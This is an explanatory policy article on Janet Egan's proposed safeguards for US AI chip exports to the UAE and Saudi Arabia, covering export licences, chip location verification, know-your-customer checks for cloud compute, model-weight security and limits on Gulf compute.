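# Janet Egan's security conditions for US AI chip exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia

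## The May 2025 deals and Egan's part in the debate

In May 2025 President Donald Trump toured the Gulf and announced plans to supply the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia with very large numbers of advanced American AI chips. Janet Egan, a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that such exports should go ahead, but only with safeguards that the US government enforces. She also argued that neither Gulf state should overtake the United States in compute, the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI systems.

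### Why the chips need a licence

AI chips are dual-use goods. The processors that run a chatbot can also train a system to write cyberattacks or sift intelligence. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, explains why chips are easier for governments to control than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but chips are physical objects that very few companies make. Nvidia holds about 90 percent of the market for data-centre AI processors, and TSMC of Taiwan produces about 90 percent of the most advanced chips.

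Her report cites two opposing trends. The compute needed to reach any given level of ability halves about every eight months, while the compute used for notable new models doubles roughly every five and a half months. So an export control can't keep a particular ability away from a rival for long, but it can influence who reaches the next one first and who has enough chips to run it for millions of users.

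The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In 2023 it extended the rules to countries including the UAE, because officials worried that China would get the chips through intermediaries (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*, Bloomberg, 2025). The 2023 rules also covered Saudi Arabia, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump to Rescind Global Chip Curbs, Prep New AI Restrictions*.

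From then on, anyone selling such chips to either country needed an export licence, which is permission from the US government to ship a controlled item to a given buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, handles these licences. Officials can refuse a licence, approve fewer chips than the buyer wants, or attach conditions about who may use the chips and what the operator must report. If the buyer breaks the conditions, officials can hold back the next shipment, but they have much less power over chips already delivered. Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief in May 2025 that once the chips have gone, "you really are not getting them back anytime soon."

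### The precedent: Microsoft and G42

The US government had already tried this kind of bargain in the UAE, on a much smaller scale. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, the country's leading state-backed AI company, to expand compute there. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. American spy agencies had warned that G42 could pass US technology to China. G42 denied any connection to the Chinese government or military.

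The Biden administration allowed the partnership on conditions. G42 agreed to divest from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company. It also had to cut ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers more generally, according to *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*, a commentary from the think tank CEPA. In December 2024, after long negotiations, the government approved the export of advanced chips to a Microsoft-run facility in the UAE.

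Egan writes that G42's Chinese investments reportedly went to another investment fund under Sheikh Tahnoon's control. If so, the company kept the letter of its promise, but Tahnoon kept control of the holdings. Hawkins and colleagues noted that some Pentagon officials also doubted G42 would ever fully separate from China, despite the UAE's assurances that it would abide by the terms. None of this is evidence that chips or secrets leaked. But it does show a weakness in the condition, which bound only one company in a country where Tahnoon chairs that company, oversees a large part of the state's wealth and runs national security.

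### The AI Diffusion Framework and its repeal

According to CEPA's commentary, the Microsoft deal led to the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration published in its last days, in January 2025. The framework replaced case-by-case bargaining with a global rule. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe it as an attempt to balance controlling the technology, promoting American products and gaining leverage for deals with individual countries.

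The Framework sorted countries into three tiers. The closest US allies could buy chips more or less freely, and adversaries such as China and Russia could buy none. Most other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, were in the middle tier and faced caps. A company in a middle-tier country could earn a larger allocation by meeting security standards and giving up Chinese technology, an arrangement that closely resembles the G42 deal. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (2025), Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put the ceiling for an approved foreign company at the equivalent of 320,000 H100s by 2027. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. American cloud companies could also build abroad, but they had to keep most of their compute in the US and could place no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. The Framework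 also set security requirements for exporting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and required cloud companies to stop Chinese customers from training frontier models on rented chips.

Many friendly governments strongly opposed the rule. Poland's deputy prime minister called it "incomprehensible", and India and Israel objected to their place in the middle tier. Egan thinks the goals were sound, but she faults Washington for imposing the scheme without real consultation and giving its partners a reason to look for other suppliers.

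The Trump administration repealed the Framework on 13 May, two days before it was due to take effect (Crouse, 2025, *Trump Rescinds Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, Huawei Chip Exports Crackdown Remains*). The Commerce Department said the requirements would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies (Associated Press, *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets*).

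Chip sales to the Gulf still needed a licence after the May 2025 repeal because the 2023 requirement stayed in place. Washington loosened its controls on the UAE only in July 2026, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. The repeal removed the written standard: the caps, the security requirements for going above them, and the rule on Chinese cloud customers. From then on, the terms of a Gulf sale depended on what officials could negotiate and chose to put into a licence.

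### The UAE deal

In the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), dated 15 May, the two governments announced a 5-gigawatt campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. G42 would build it, starting with 1 gigawatt. American companies would operate the data centres, and the governments reserved the computing power for large US cloud companies and other approved providers. The UAE promised in general terms to prevent diversion, which means the movement of chips to countries or users not allowed to have them. The announcement does not include the number of chips the UAE could buy.

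That number, the most quoted fact about the deal, came from press reports based on anonymous sources. Two days earlier, Hawkins and colleagues had reported that the UAE might import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027, with one-fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres in the country. Their sources stressed that the deal was still under negotiation and could change. Reuters separately reported a preliminary agreement on the same annual figure, according to Semafor's *UAE secures AI chips after Donald Trump's visit* (2025). Egan's report mentions a possible extension to 2030.

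Bloomberg's sources expected G42 to buy the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal, about four times the 320,000 that the Framework would have allowed it. If the deal runs for three years, G42's fifth comes to 300,000 chips, so each must be equivalent to between three and five H100s. A raw chip count can therefore greatly understate the computing power being exported.

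Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* estimates that the full 5-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi could power up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. The largest AI cluster in the world at the time, Elon Musk's Colossus in Tennessee, had 200,000 high-end chips. The campus would have about thirty times the power capacity of the Microsoft–G42 data centres, which total 160 megawatts.

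Egan describes the deal as requiring G42 to build an equivalent facility in the United States for every one in the UAE. In the vaguer official text, a G42-led consortium invests in AI infrastructure "in the UAE and globally, including in the US". The one-for-one version appears in the Oman Observer's *Is Trump trading away America's tech future?*, again from unnamed sources. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, later said publicly that the company would "continue to match in the US" what it builds at home, as quoted in The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025). That is a public commitment by the company, but it doesn't specify how the two governments would measure a match or what happens if G42 falls behind.

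### The Saudi deals

Saudi Arabia's deals were separate company agreements rather than one government plan. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched a new AI company, Humain, on 12 May, and the American chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm announced deals with it during the same trip, as Gunia reported in *Will 'massive' Gulf deals cement the US lead in the race*. According to Egan's report, Humain had agreements for 500 megawatts of compute from Nvidia and another 500 from AMD, which together make up the 1 gigawatt that most accounts give for the kingdom. AMD valued its project at $10 billion.

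Nvidia's first delivery would be 18,000 chips for a 500-megawatt data centre, according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025). Just Security's estimate for Abu Dhabi implies about 2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 18,000 chips would use some 36 megawatts, or 7 percent of the site's capacity, and the rest was only planned.

DataVolt, a Saudi data-centre company, also announced a $20 billion partnership with the American server maker Super Micro. Oracle, Google, Salesforce and Uber committed to invest a combined $80 billion in technology in both countries. The White House presented all the deals as part of a Saudi promise to invest $600 billion in the United States.

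None of these announcements authorized any shipments, so the May figures are best read as ambitions. That same week, BIS issued guidance that the deals needed its approval, and a Commerce Department official told Axios that the point was to stop adversaries from getting American chips through workarounds. In November 2025, the department approved exports of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

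### Where Egan stood

Egan had been a director in Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and had worked on 5G security, foreign interference and supply chains. She later became deputy director of CNAS's technology and national security programme, according to her author page, Just Security's *Janet Egan*. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so her views are her own. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, funded her report. She thanks Sam Winter-Levy, among others, for comments on drafts. He co-wrote the two Carnegie analyses above, so any agreement between him and Egan is not wholly independent evidence.

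Egan supported AI deals in principle. In February 2025, she and two colleagues urged the administration to strengthen American leadership through strategic AI deals with international partners, according to CNAS's (2025) summary of their op-ed in TIME. In May, she objected to tying chip exports to trade. The UAE had pledged in March to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States, which helped its case for more chips, and the Saudi announcements were part of the $600 billion package. "AI chips should not be bargaining chips for broader trade deals," she says in *Trump's Middle East AI Bet Sparks Security Concerns*, an article from the week of the trip. She feared that Washington would give up its lead in AI for a short-term gain in trade.

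Her two main texts on the deals are an interview later in May with The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, and the July report *Global Compute and National Security*. The interview is mostly about the risks, chiefly smuggling and Chinese customers renting the chips through the cloud. The report gives more space to the case for selling the chips.

That case relies on the example of Huawei, which installed its 5G equipment around the world before the United States and its allies decided it was a security risk. Removing it has been slow and expensive, and the British operator BT estimated its own cost at about $646 million. Egan expects AI data centres to be at least as hard to replace, so she wants American hardware in place before China has enough of its own to offer. She sees the Gulf's money and energy as both an attraction and a threat. New data centres in Virginia wait four to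 seven years for a grid connection, while the Gulf monarchies can change a law that gets in the way within weeks.

Egan would divide compute by scale. Frontier compute, enough to train the most capable models of the day, should stay in the United States and with its closest allies. Other partners should get subfrontier compute, which is anything less. This division also explains how she can accept autocracies as customers while opposing their leadership in AI. She told The Cipher Brief that democracy can't be a prerequisite for a deal, but said during Trump's trip that she would not want an authoritarian regime leading the world in AI.

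But the Abu Dhabi campus doesn't look subfrontier. Her own report cites an estimate that training a leading model will take 5 gigawatts as soon as 2030, which is the planned size of the site. One could reply that American companies would run most of the campus, so its compute would effectively be American despite its location. The strength of that reply depends on whether the campus would be one giant cluster or several smaller ones, and whether G42 would own all of it and rent space to the Americans. Just Security listed both questions as unsettled in May 2025. If G42 owned the whole campus, the UAE might try to take control of every chip there.

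## The safeguards Egan proposed and how each would work

Egan wants a Gulf chip deal to keep the chips where Washington licensed them to go, stop Chinese users from renting them undetected, protect the AI models that run on them from theft, and prevent the UAE or Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in compute. Her report covers diversion, rental and theft in one sentence, in its discussion of the UAE. For details, she refers readers to the security requirements of the repealed AI Diffusion Framework, which she calls "a baseline to build upon."

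Those requirements, as BIS published them in January 2025, apply to "validated end users", data-centre companies that BIS approves in advance so that they don't need a licence for every shipment. One part of the text, on policy, limits how much compute a company may put abroad and what it may train there. Another part, headed "Security Requirements", covers ownership, buildings, networks, shipping and staff. Egan may mean the whole text or only the part with that heading, which doesn't include the limits on compute. BIS told its officials in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. But the requirements were still in the federal regulations in August 2026, as the copy in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* shows.

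Egan is much vaguer about Saudi Arabia. She lists no security measures for the kingdom and writes only that the US and Saudi governments need to negotiate further over how much compute it should get and with what safeguards. This is odd because, by her own account, Saudi Arabia is in one respect the harder case. It hasn't claimed to be cutting its technology ties with China, and Huawei is its main supplier of 5G equipment. The Framework would have required an approved company to show that it no longer depended on advanced Chinese chips, or on telecoms equipment that US regulators had blacklisted. Humain could perhaps meet that test inside its own data centres while the phone networks around them still used Huawei equipment.

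### Keeping the chips in the country

An exported chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them could send it on to China. Egan told The Cipher Brief that governments could manage this risk "pretty well" with inspections, and perhaps with technology on the chips that reports their location.

An inspector checks for smuggling by counting the chips at the data centre and comparing the count with the records. The Framework would have supplied those records by requiring companies to tell BIS, every 1 February and 1 August, how many advanced chips they had bought, installed and moved at each site, and how many they had lost, broken or resold. Companies would also have had to track chips in transit and report any theft within 30 days.

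An inspector sees a data centre only on the day of the visit, and an operator who knows the date can prepare for it. Egan doesn't say how often inspectors should visit, whether they should give notice, or whether American officials would have a right to enter a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

Location verification could cover the time between visits. In the leading method, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message. The chip proves its identity by signing its reply with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and the server times the round trip. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 6,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, can't answer an Abu Dhabi server in less than 40 milliseconds.

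IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper from a US think tank, argues that such delays are harder to fake than GPS and precise enough for export controls. Later measurements support the claim about precision. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test that placed an older Nvidia chip, the V100, within 270 kilometres of its declared site and a newer B200 within 44 kilometres. The researchers identified each chip by a physical fingerprint instead of a built-in key, but the timing works the same way. An error of 270 kilometres is too large to pinpoint a building but small enough to tell the UAE from China.

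A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one proves very little because the operator can add delay. The operator can also block the test or cut the power. The warning sign would therefore be a chip in Abu Dhabi that stops replying in time, and officials would need an inspector to find out whether it is broken, switched off or gone.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reached a similar view of how to combine the two methods. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, explained their results to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* They compared five kinds of check, including video inspections and inventory software, and found that only physical inspections and timed signals were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than timed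 signals. The researchers would still use inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

In July 2025, Egan thought the technology needed more development and testing before it went into commercial chips, and she wanted the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to fund the work. By late 2026, developers had demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s, according to Dorsey (2026) in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that manufacturers could deliver it as a firmware update, which would avoid the need to redesign the chips.

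Nvidia also has software that can show operators where their chips are, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. Nvidia describes it as "opt-in" and "customer-installed", so it helps honest operators manage their chips, but a smuggler can leave it off. Converge Digest reports that the software can confirm a chip's identity only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. That limit wouldn't be a problem in the Gulf, since the GB300s that Washington approved in November 2025 are Blackwell chips.

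It is less clear whether anyone will make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way to detect diverted chips. In a March 2026 letter, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it. Even so, his account is more persuasive than the association's letter, given the demonstrations and Nvidia's own software.

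By July 2026 the bill was on course to be included in the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Legislators were still negotiating in mid-November. Even if the bill passes, it may not lead to tracking. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that on-site audits alone would satisfy the March version, which calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require surprise ones.

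### Knowing who rents the chips

Egan considers remote access a greater worry than smuggling, because a Chinese company can rent computing time over the internet on chips that stay in Abu Dhabi. She told The Cipher Brief in May 2025 that even American cloud companies had no legal duty to find out in any depth who their customers were. She proposes know-your-customer checks and insists that they can't be "an on-paper regime."

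She had worked out the idea two years earlier at the Harvard Kennedy School, with Lennart Heim, who was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. Their paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), adapts the checks that banks use to help expose money laundering. The scheme would apply only to customers who use very large amounts of compute, starting at about the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Providers already count chip-hours to bill customers, so they can see when one is nearing the threshold. Egan and Heim suggest issuing warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold and cutting off any customer who reaches it without a completed check.

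For the check, the provider would first collect proof of incorporation, the names of the directors, the purpose of the work and the names of anyone to whom the customer will sublet the chips. It would also have to identify every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company or exercises substantial control over it. The provider would have to alert the government if the customer's money came from an unclear source, if large amounts of data flowed to a country of concern, or if the customer ordered far more compute than leading models need.

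Customers could try to evade the scheme by splitting a large project among several providers, much as people split bank deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. To catch this, cloud companies would have to share information about their customers, which US competition law may restrict. Splitting would also put the evader at a disadvantage, since training works best on one large cluster of connected chips. The banking precedent suggests that companies may not comply voluntarily. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reporting rose sharply.

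Egan and Heim thought rented compute was easier to control than exported chips, because a provider can cut off a customer at any moment but nobody can recall a chip. They therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers. The argument works well when the provider is an American company under American law. It is weaker for the chips going to G42, because an Emirati company would check the customers, and Egan warns that such duties are harder to supervise once another country takes them on.

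Egan's 2025 report recommends confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data encrypted even while the chips process it. This is meant to reassure governments that fear American surveillance, and one of her examples is Microsoft's cloud for the Abu Dhabi government. But as the 2023 paper had already acknowledged, this encryption can stop a provider from seeing what a customer is doing. The provider still knows how many chips the customer uses, for how long and how they are connected, but those facts only hint at the purpose. Confidential computing therefore makes it more important to establish who the customer is.

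The report doesn't specify who in the Gulf would carry out the checks, who would audit them or at what level of compute they should begin. The 2023 threshold doesn't fully settle that level, because Egan and Heim designed it for training and left out the compute that companies use to run finished models.

### An example: a shell company in Dubai

Suppose a blacklisted Chinese AI developer sets up a company in Dubai. A local businessman holds 80 percent of the shares, and a Hong Kong firm the developer owns holds the other 20 percent. The company rents 32,000 H100s in an Abu Dhabi data centre for three months. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that, so the total is roughly 10²⁶ operations. Engineers in China log in, train a model and download its weights.

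Location verification would not detect a file being sent to China from rented chips in Abu Dhabi. Each chip would still reply from Abu Dhabi on time, and an inspector would still count all 32,000, because none would have moved. Ending the rental afterwards would not recover the file.

A superficial customer check would miss it too, because the incorporation papers are genuine and the Hong Kong firm's stake is below the 25 percent line. The provider would have to find the developer under the other half of the definition, substantial control. The best place to start is the source of the money, which is harder to fake than the addresses from which engineers connect. At $2 per chip-hour the bill is about $140 million, and a new company with no products should have to explain where that came from. The provider would also need to ask who hired the engineers, who can give them orders and where the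 finished model will go.

Huawei has already used a shell company to obtain more than 2.9 million advanced chips from TSMC, according to Egan's report, and she blames TSMC's shallow checks.

Under the Framework, an approved company needed permission from BIS to train an advanced model in a country outside the top tier, or to rent chips to a customer based in such a country for that purpose. Without that permission, the data centre would have had to turn the Dubai company away even if it really were Emirati. But the rule covered only models with private weights that were trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains. If the shell company rented 30,000 chips instead of 32,000, it would stay just below the limit, and the customer check would again be the only obstacle.

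### Protecting the models from theft

American companies will want to run their best models in the Gulf, and anyone who copies a model's weights can use the model without paying to train it. The thief could be an outside hacker, an employee or someone with physical access to the servers. Egan asks for "strong cybersecurity and physical security standards" and leaves the specifics to the Framework, which sets them out in detail.

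BIS required data centres to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest US government security standard for ordinary cloud services, and to pass an outside audit every year. Server rooms could have no windows. Each site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Nobody who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China, or of other countries under a US arms embargo, could enter unescorted. Former employees of companies from those countries needed extra vetting.

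The rule required model weights to be stored on dedicated devices and limited how fast data could leave through any connection. Any connection fast enough to leak the whole model within six months had to go through a narrow, closely reviewed interface. This threshold is strict. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, they could all leak in six months at about 127 kilobytes a second, which is much slower than most home broadband.

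The Framework also restricted who could hold the weights of advanced models. Outside the top-tier countries, a company from a top-tier country had to own or operate the data centre that stored them. An American company could therefore keep its weights in a data centre that G42 owned, provided the American company ran it, but G42 could not store them in a data centre that it both owned and ran.

Theft of an AI model would be the hardest failure to notice because, unlike taking a chip, copying a file leaves nothing missing. The signs would be an unusual flow of data or a strange entry in the access logs. If staff missed them, the first evidence might be a rival system that behaves much like the stolen one. An annual audit can confirm that the alarms work, but not that nobody has copied the model.

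The standards also protect much better against thieves than against a host government. BIS told companies to have procedures against the seizure of chips, but guards in Abu Dhabi work under Emirati law, and a private operator could do little if the state demanded entry. Egan asks what the UAE might do once it no longer needs American partners, but she doesn't say what should happen then to the model weights stored there.

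### Keeping the largest clusters at home

Egan's last safeguard concerns the quantity of chips exported. It relies on her distinction between frontier and subfrontier compute, which she draws because she expects new and possibly dangerous abilities to appear first in the largest data centres. Among the closest allies, she names only Australia and the United Kingdom as partners for frontier training. She suggests a remote site in Australia, modelled on Pine Gap, the secret base that the US and Australia have shared since the 1960s. But she concedes that Britain has expensive energy and slow permits, and that Australia's solar and wind power is intermittent.

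Egan sets no ceiling for the Gulf in chips, gigawatts or share of the world total, so this safeguard can only be tested against the other figures in her report. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that training a leading model would take 5 gigawatts, which the full Abu Dhabi campus would supply. RAND, a research organisation, puts the need as high as 8 gigawatts. Humain's chief executive has talked about a 6.6-gigawatt facility by 2034. If "subfrontier" means too small to train a leading model, neither site would qualify on the lower estimate, though both would fall below RAND's upper figure.

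Smaller sites can also fail the test, depending on when they open. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, the campus's first gigawatt could power about 500,000 B200s. xAI trained Grok 4, which Egan calls the best-performing model of July 2025, on a cluster of 200,000 chips. A one-gigawatt site would have been at the frontier that summer, but it would supply only a fifth of the power the Institute for Progress expects a leading model to need in 2030.

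To account for this change, the Framework limited shares instead of amounts. BIS let an approved American company place no more than 50 percent of its AI computing power outside the United States, 25 percent outside the top tier, and 7 percent in any one middle-tier country.

Under the reported UAE deal, American companies would receive about 400,000 chips a year. To keep one year's delivery within the 7 percent limit, they would together need about 5.7 million chips of similar power worldwide, and about 17 million after three years of deliveries. The limit would let their Gulf data centres grow only as fast as their computing capacity elsewhere, which is close to what Egan wants.

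A percentage cap doesn't limit the size of any one cluster. A company with 5 million chips could put 350,000 of them in a single Emirati building and stay within the rule. The Framework's ban on training advanced models would have limited that building to running models or training smaller ones. But a fixed training threshold goes out of date quickly. Grok 4, released six months after BIS published the Framework, took about 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, more than six times the threshold.

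Egan's plan has a cap only if her "baseline" includes these limits, rather than just the part headed "Security Requirements". Under that cap, the Abu Dhabi campus could reach 5 gigawatts only if American capacity elsewhere grew much faster. Officials could easily foresee a breach, because a site this size takes years to build and its chips arrive in batches that need licences. But each batch is small compared with the total American stock, so without a numerical limit officials cannot tell which one to refuse.

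## Whether Washington could obtain and enforce the safeguards

Few people responded directly to Egan's July report. She discussed it at an online launch on 29 July 2025 with Winter-Levy, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network and Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation. The wider debate was about the Gulf deals themselves, and much of it came before her report. Winter-Levy and Heim had both commented on a draft, so their agreement with Egan isn't independent support.

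### Would strict terms push the Gulf towards China?

If American conditions are too burdensome, the UAE and Saudi Arabia might buy from Huawei instead. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, worried in June 2025 that overly tight regulation could hand the market to China, as Alper reported in *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled* (2025). Soliman (2025), of the Middle East Institute in Washington, argued that turning the two countries away out of suspicion would create "a vacuum that China will be quick to fill." Both men were discussing American policy in general rather than Egan's proposals, and Soliman was warning against refusing the Gulf altogether, which she doesn't suggest.

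Egan argues that China could hardly fill the huge data centres the Gulf wants, because it can't make enough advanced chips for its own AI companies. Some analysts put China at least four years behind the United States in hardware. The UAE may resist the conditions, she writes, but without another supplier its best option is probably to accept them.

Production figures from the time support her argument. Just Security cites public reports that SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, produced about 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2024 and would produce about 400,000 in 2025. Even if Huawei had sent all 400,000 to Abu Dhabi, the UAE would have received fewer chips than its reported yearly allowance of 500,000 from Nvidia, whose chips are also more powerful. The first planned deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved 3,000.

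The shortage apparently continued into 2026. In a January letter, members of Congress told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that China still couldn't produce the advanced chips its AI industry needed (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They were defending export controls, so they had a reason to stress that the controls worked. Their letter supports Egan's reply for the start of the year, but it covers China's production rather than its exports and can't show what Huawei sold abroad later.

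The letter was a protest against Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Such sales could weaken Egan's argument, because if Chinese companies can buy American chips, Huawei can sell more of its own abroad. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, had already warned that China's progress in chips might be shortening the time left to make deals on American terms.

Egan's reply is also much stronger for large projects than for small ones. Her report argues that countries will accept inferior Chinese technology when better technology is too expensive or complicated to get, and a long list of American conditions makes US chips more complicated to get. A Gulf ministry that needs a few thousand chips to run a chatbot could make do with Huawei's, but G42 couldn't fill a gigawatt campus with them. Strict terms are therefore least likely to push buyers to Chinese chips for the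 largest clusters, which are the ones Egan most wants to control.

Lenient terms wouldn't necessarily win the Gulf over either. Sacks has said that the administration's AI diplomacy "boxes China out of the Middle East", but Fast Company's *Can Trump's AI diplomacy succeed or is it doomed to fail* (2025) argues that no number of chips would persuade the Gulf states to break with China. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* gives examples of their deep ties to China. The UAE's government services platform runs on the cloud of Tencent, a Chinese company, and the venture arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco joined a $400 million investment round in Zhipu, a Chinese AI company.

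Lawfare takes a position close to Egan's, arguing that because only the United States can supply advanced chips at scale, Washington should demand more in return, including limits on Gulf investment in Chinese AI. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to RAND, told Axios that the Gulf states would always be "hedging their bets and not picking a side." If he is right, Washington has little to gain by relaxing its terms, because the Gulf would keep its Chinese partners anyway. The one real precedent also supports firm terms, since G42 agreed to break with Huawei to get its deal with Microsoft.

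### Can Washington enforce the terms?

Egan told The Cipher Brief in May 2025 that getting and enforcing sufficient guardrails would be "very difficult but not impossible." She thought the government would need to put a lot of money and attention into it.

Sacks thought the problem was much smaller. At an Amazon conference seven weeks before Egan's report came out, he said AI chips come in two-ton server racks eight feet tall. "They don't walk out doors," he said, and he thought checking where they were was very easy. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made much the same argument that August, according to The National (2026).

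In a post quoted in TechRepublic's *Trump Expected to Use AI Chips Dominance to Forge Middle East Deals* (2025), Sacks supported sales to partners that accept "reasonable security conditions." Adamson told The Cipher Brief that he favoured a "trust-but-verify" approach but that officials had not yet worked out the details.

The record on smuggling is hard to reconcile with his confidence. Egan's report cites an estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. It also lists three shipments that journalists uncovered, for which Chinese buyers paid about $103 million, $120 million and $230 million. BIS's enforcement budget for fiscal year 2024 was $57 million.

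In March 2026 the US Justice Department announced charges against Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two others over an alleged scheme to divert American AI chips to China. The department said the scheme had sent "massive quantities of servers" there. If the allegations are true, the weight of the equipment did little to prevent its diversion.

Still, the $57 million is a poor guide to what it would cost to police the Gulf. The estimate of 140,000 chips covers smuggling into China from anywhere in the world. A few very large data centres, most of them run by American companies, should be much easier to watch than a global trade in resold servers. Adamson had visited one data centre in the UAE and thought many of its controls were robust, but said Washington needed to be sure the Commerce Department had the capacity to check them.

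Egan's report suggests that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lacked the resources to enforce the safeguards. Its licensing workload had doubled in a decade, and its staff still used computer systems from the early 2000s. For the 2026 fiscal year, the department asked Congress to raise the bureau's budget from $171 million to $303 million, which shows how far it thought BIS's funding fell short. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, urged Congress to approve that sum or something close to it so that BIS could handle the Gulf deals. If Congress approved the full request and about a third went to enforcement, BIS would have roughly $100 million a year to enforce export controls worldwide.

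Egan and Sacks disagree less about smuggling than they seem to, since she also thought inspections could manage it. His point about heavy racks doesn't apply to remote access, which worried her more. CFR's *Trump's AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025) refers to "ample evidence" that Chinese firms have used shell companies to reach advanced American chips through cloud providers in Southeast Asia.

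The rules also had gaps. The Commerce Department did not issue guidance to close a possible loophole for exports to the overseas units of Chinese companies until the end of May 2026 (Alper, 2026). A larger inspection staff can't do much about sales that exporters believe are legal.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think the strongest enforcement tool is the threat to refuse future licences. AI chips last only three to five years, so a buyer that breaks the terms would soon need replacements it couldn't get. The threat doesn't require many inspectors, but it depends on reliable information about violations and a government willing to lose a customer. In July 2026 the administration removed the UAE's licence requirement for AI chips, a decision that more money for BIS wouldn't have prevented. It reportedly did so against the advice of career staff, according to a letter from the Senate Banking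 Committee.

A private contract can help enforce the safeguards. Chavez describes the agreement behind Microsoft's partnership with G42, which sets up a joint compliance committee that is supposed to meet every quarter. If G42 breaks the terms, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the UAE's courts. But the companies haven't released the text, and the agreement appears to cover only the systems Microsoft runs. In October 2025 Chavez found no equivalent for Stargate UAE, the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, or for Humain's deals with Nvidia and Amazon.

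### Should exports on this scale happen at all?

Days before Trump's tour, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) argued in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* against moving large amounts of AI infrastructure to the Gulf. American companies were already trying to buy every chip they could find, so each chip that went to a Gulf company would be one fewer for American companies.

They didn't think Washington could solve this by selling only to American companies in the region. Once one developer moved there for cheap energy and state money, its rivals would feel pressure to follow. The United States had spent half a century trying to escape its dependence on Middle Eastern oil, and they feared it would create a similar dependence in AI.

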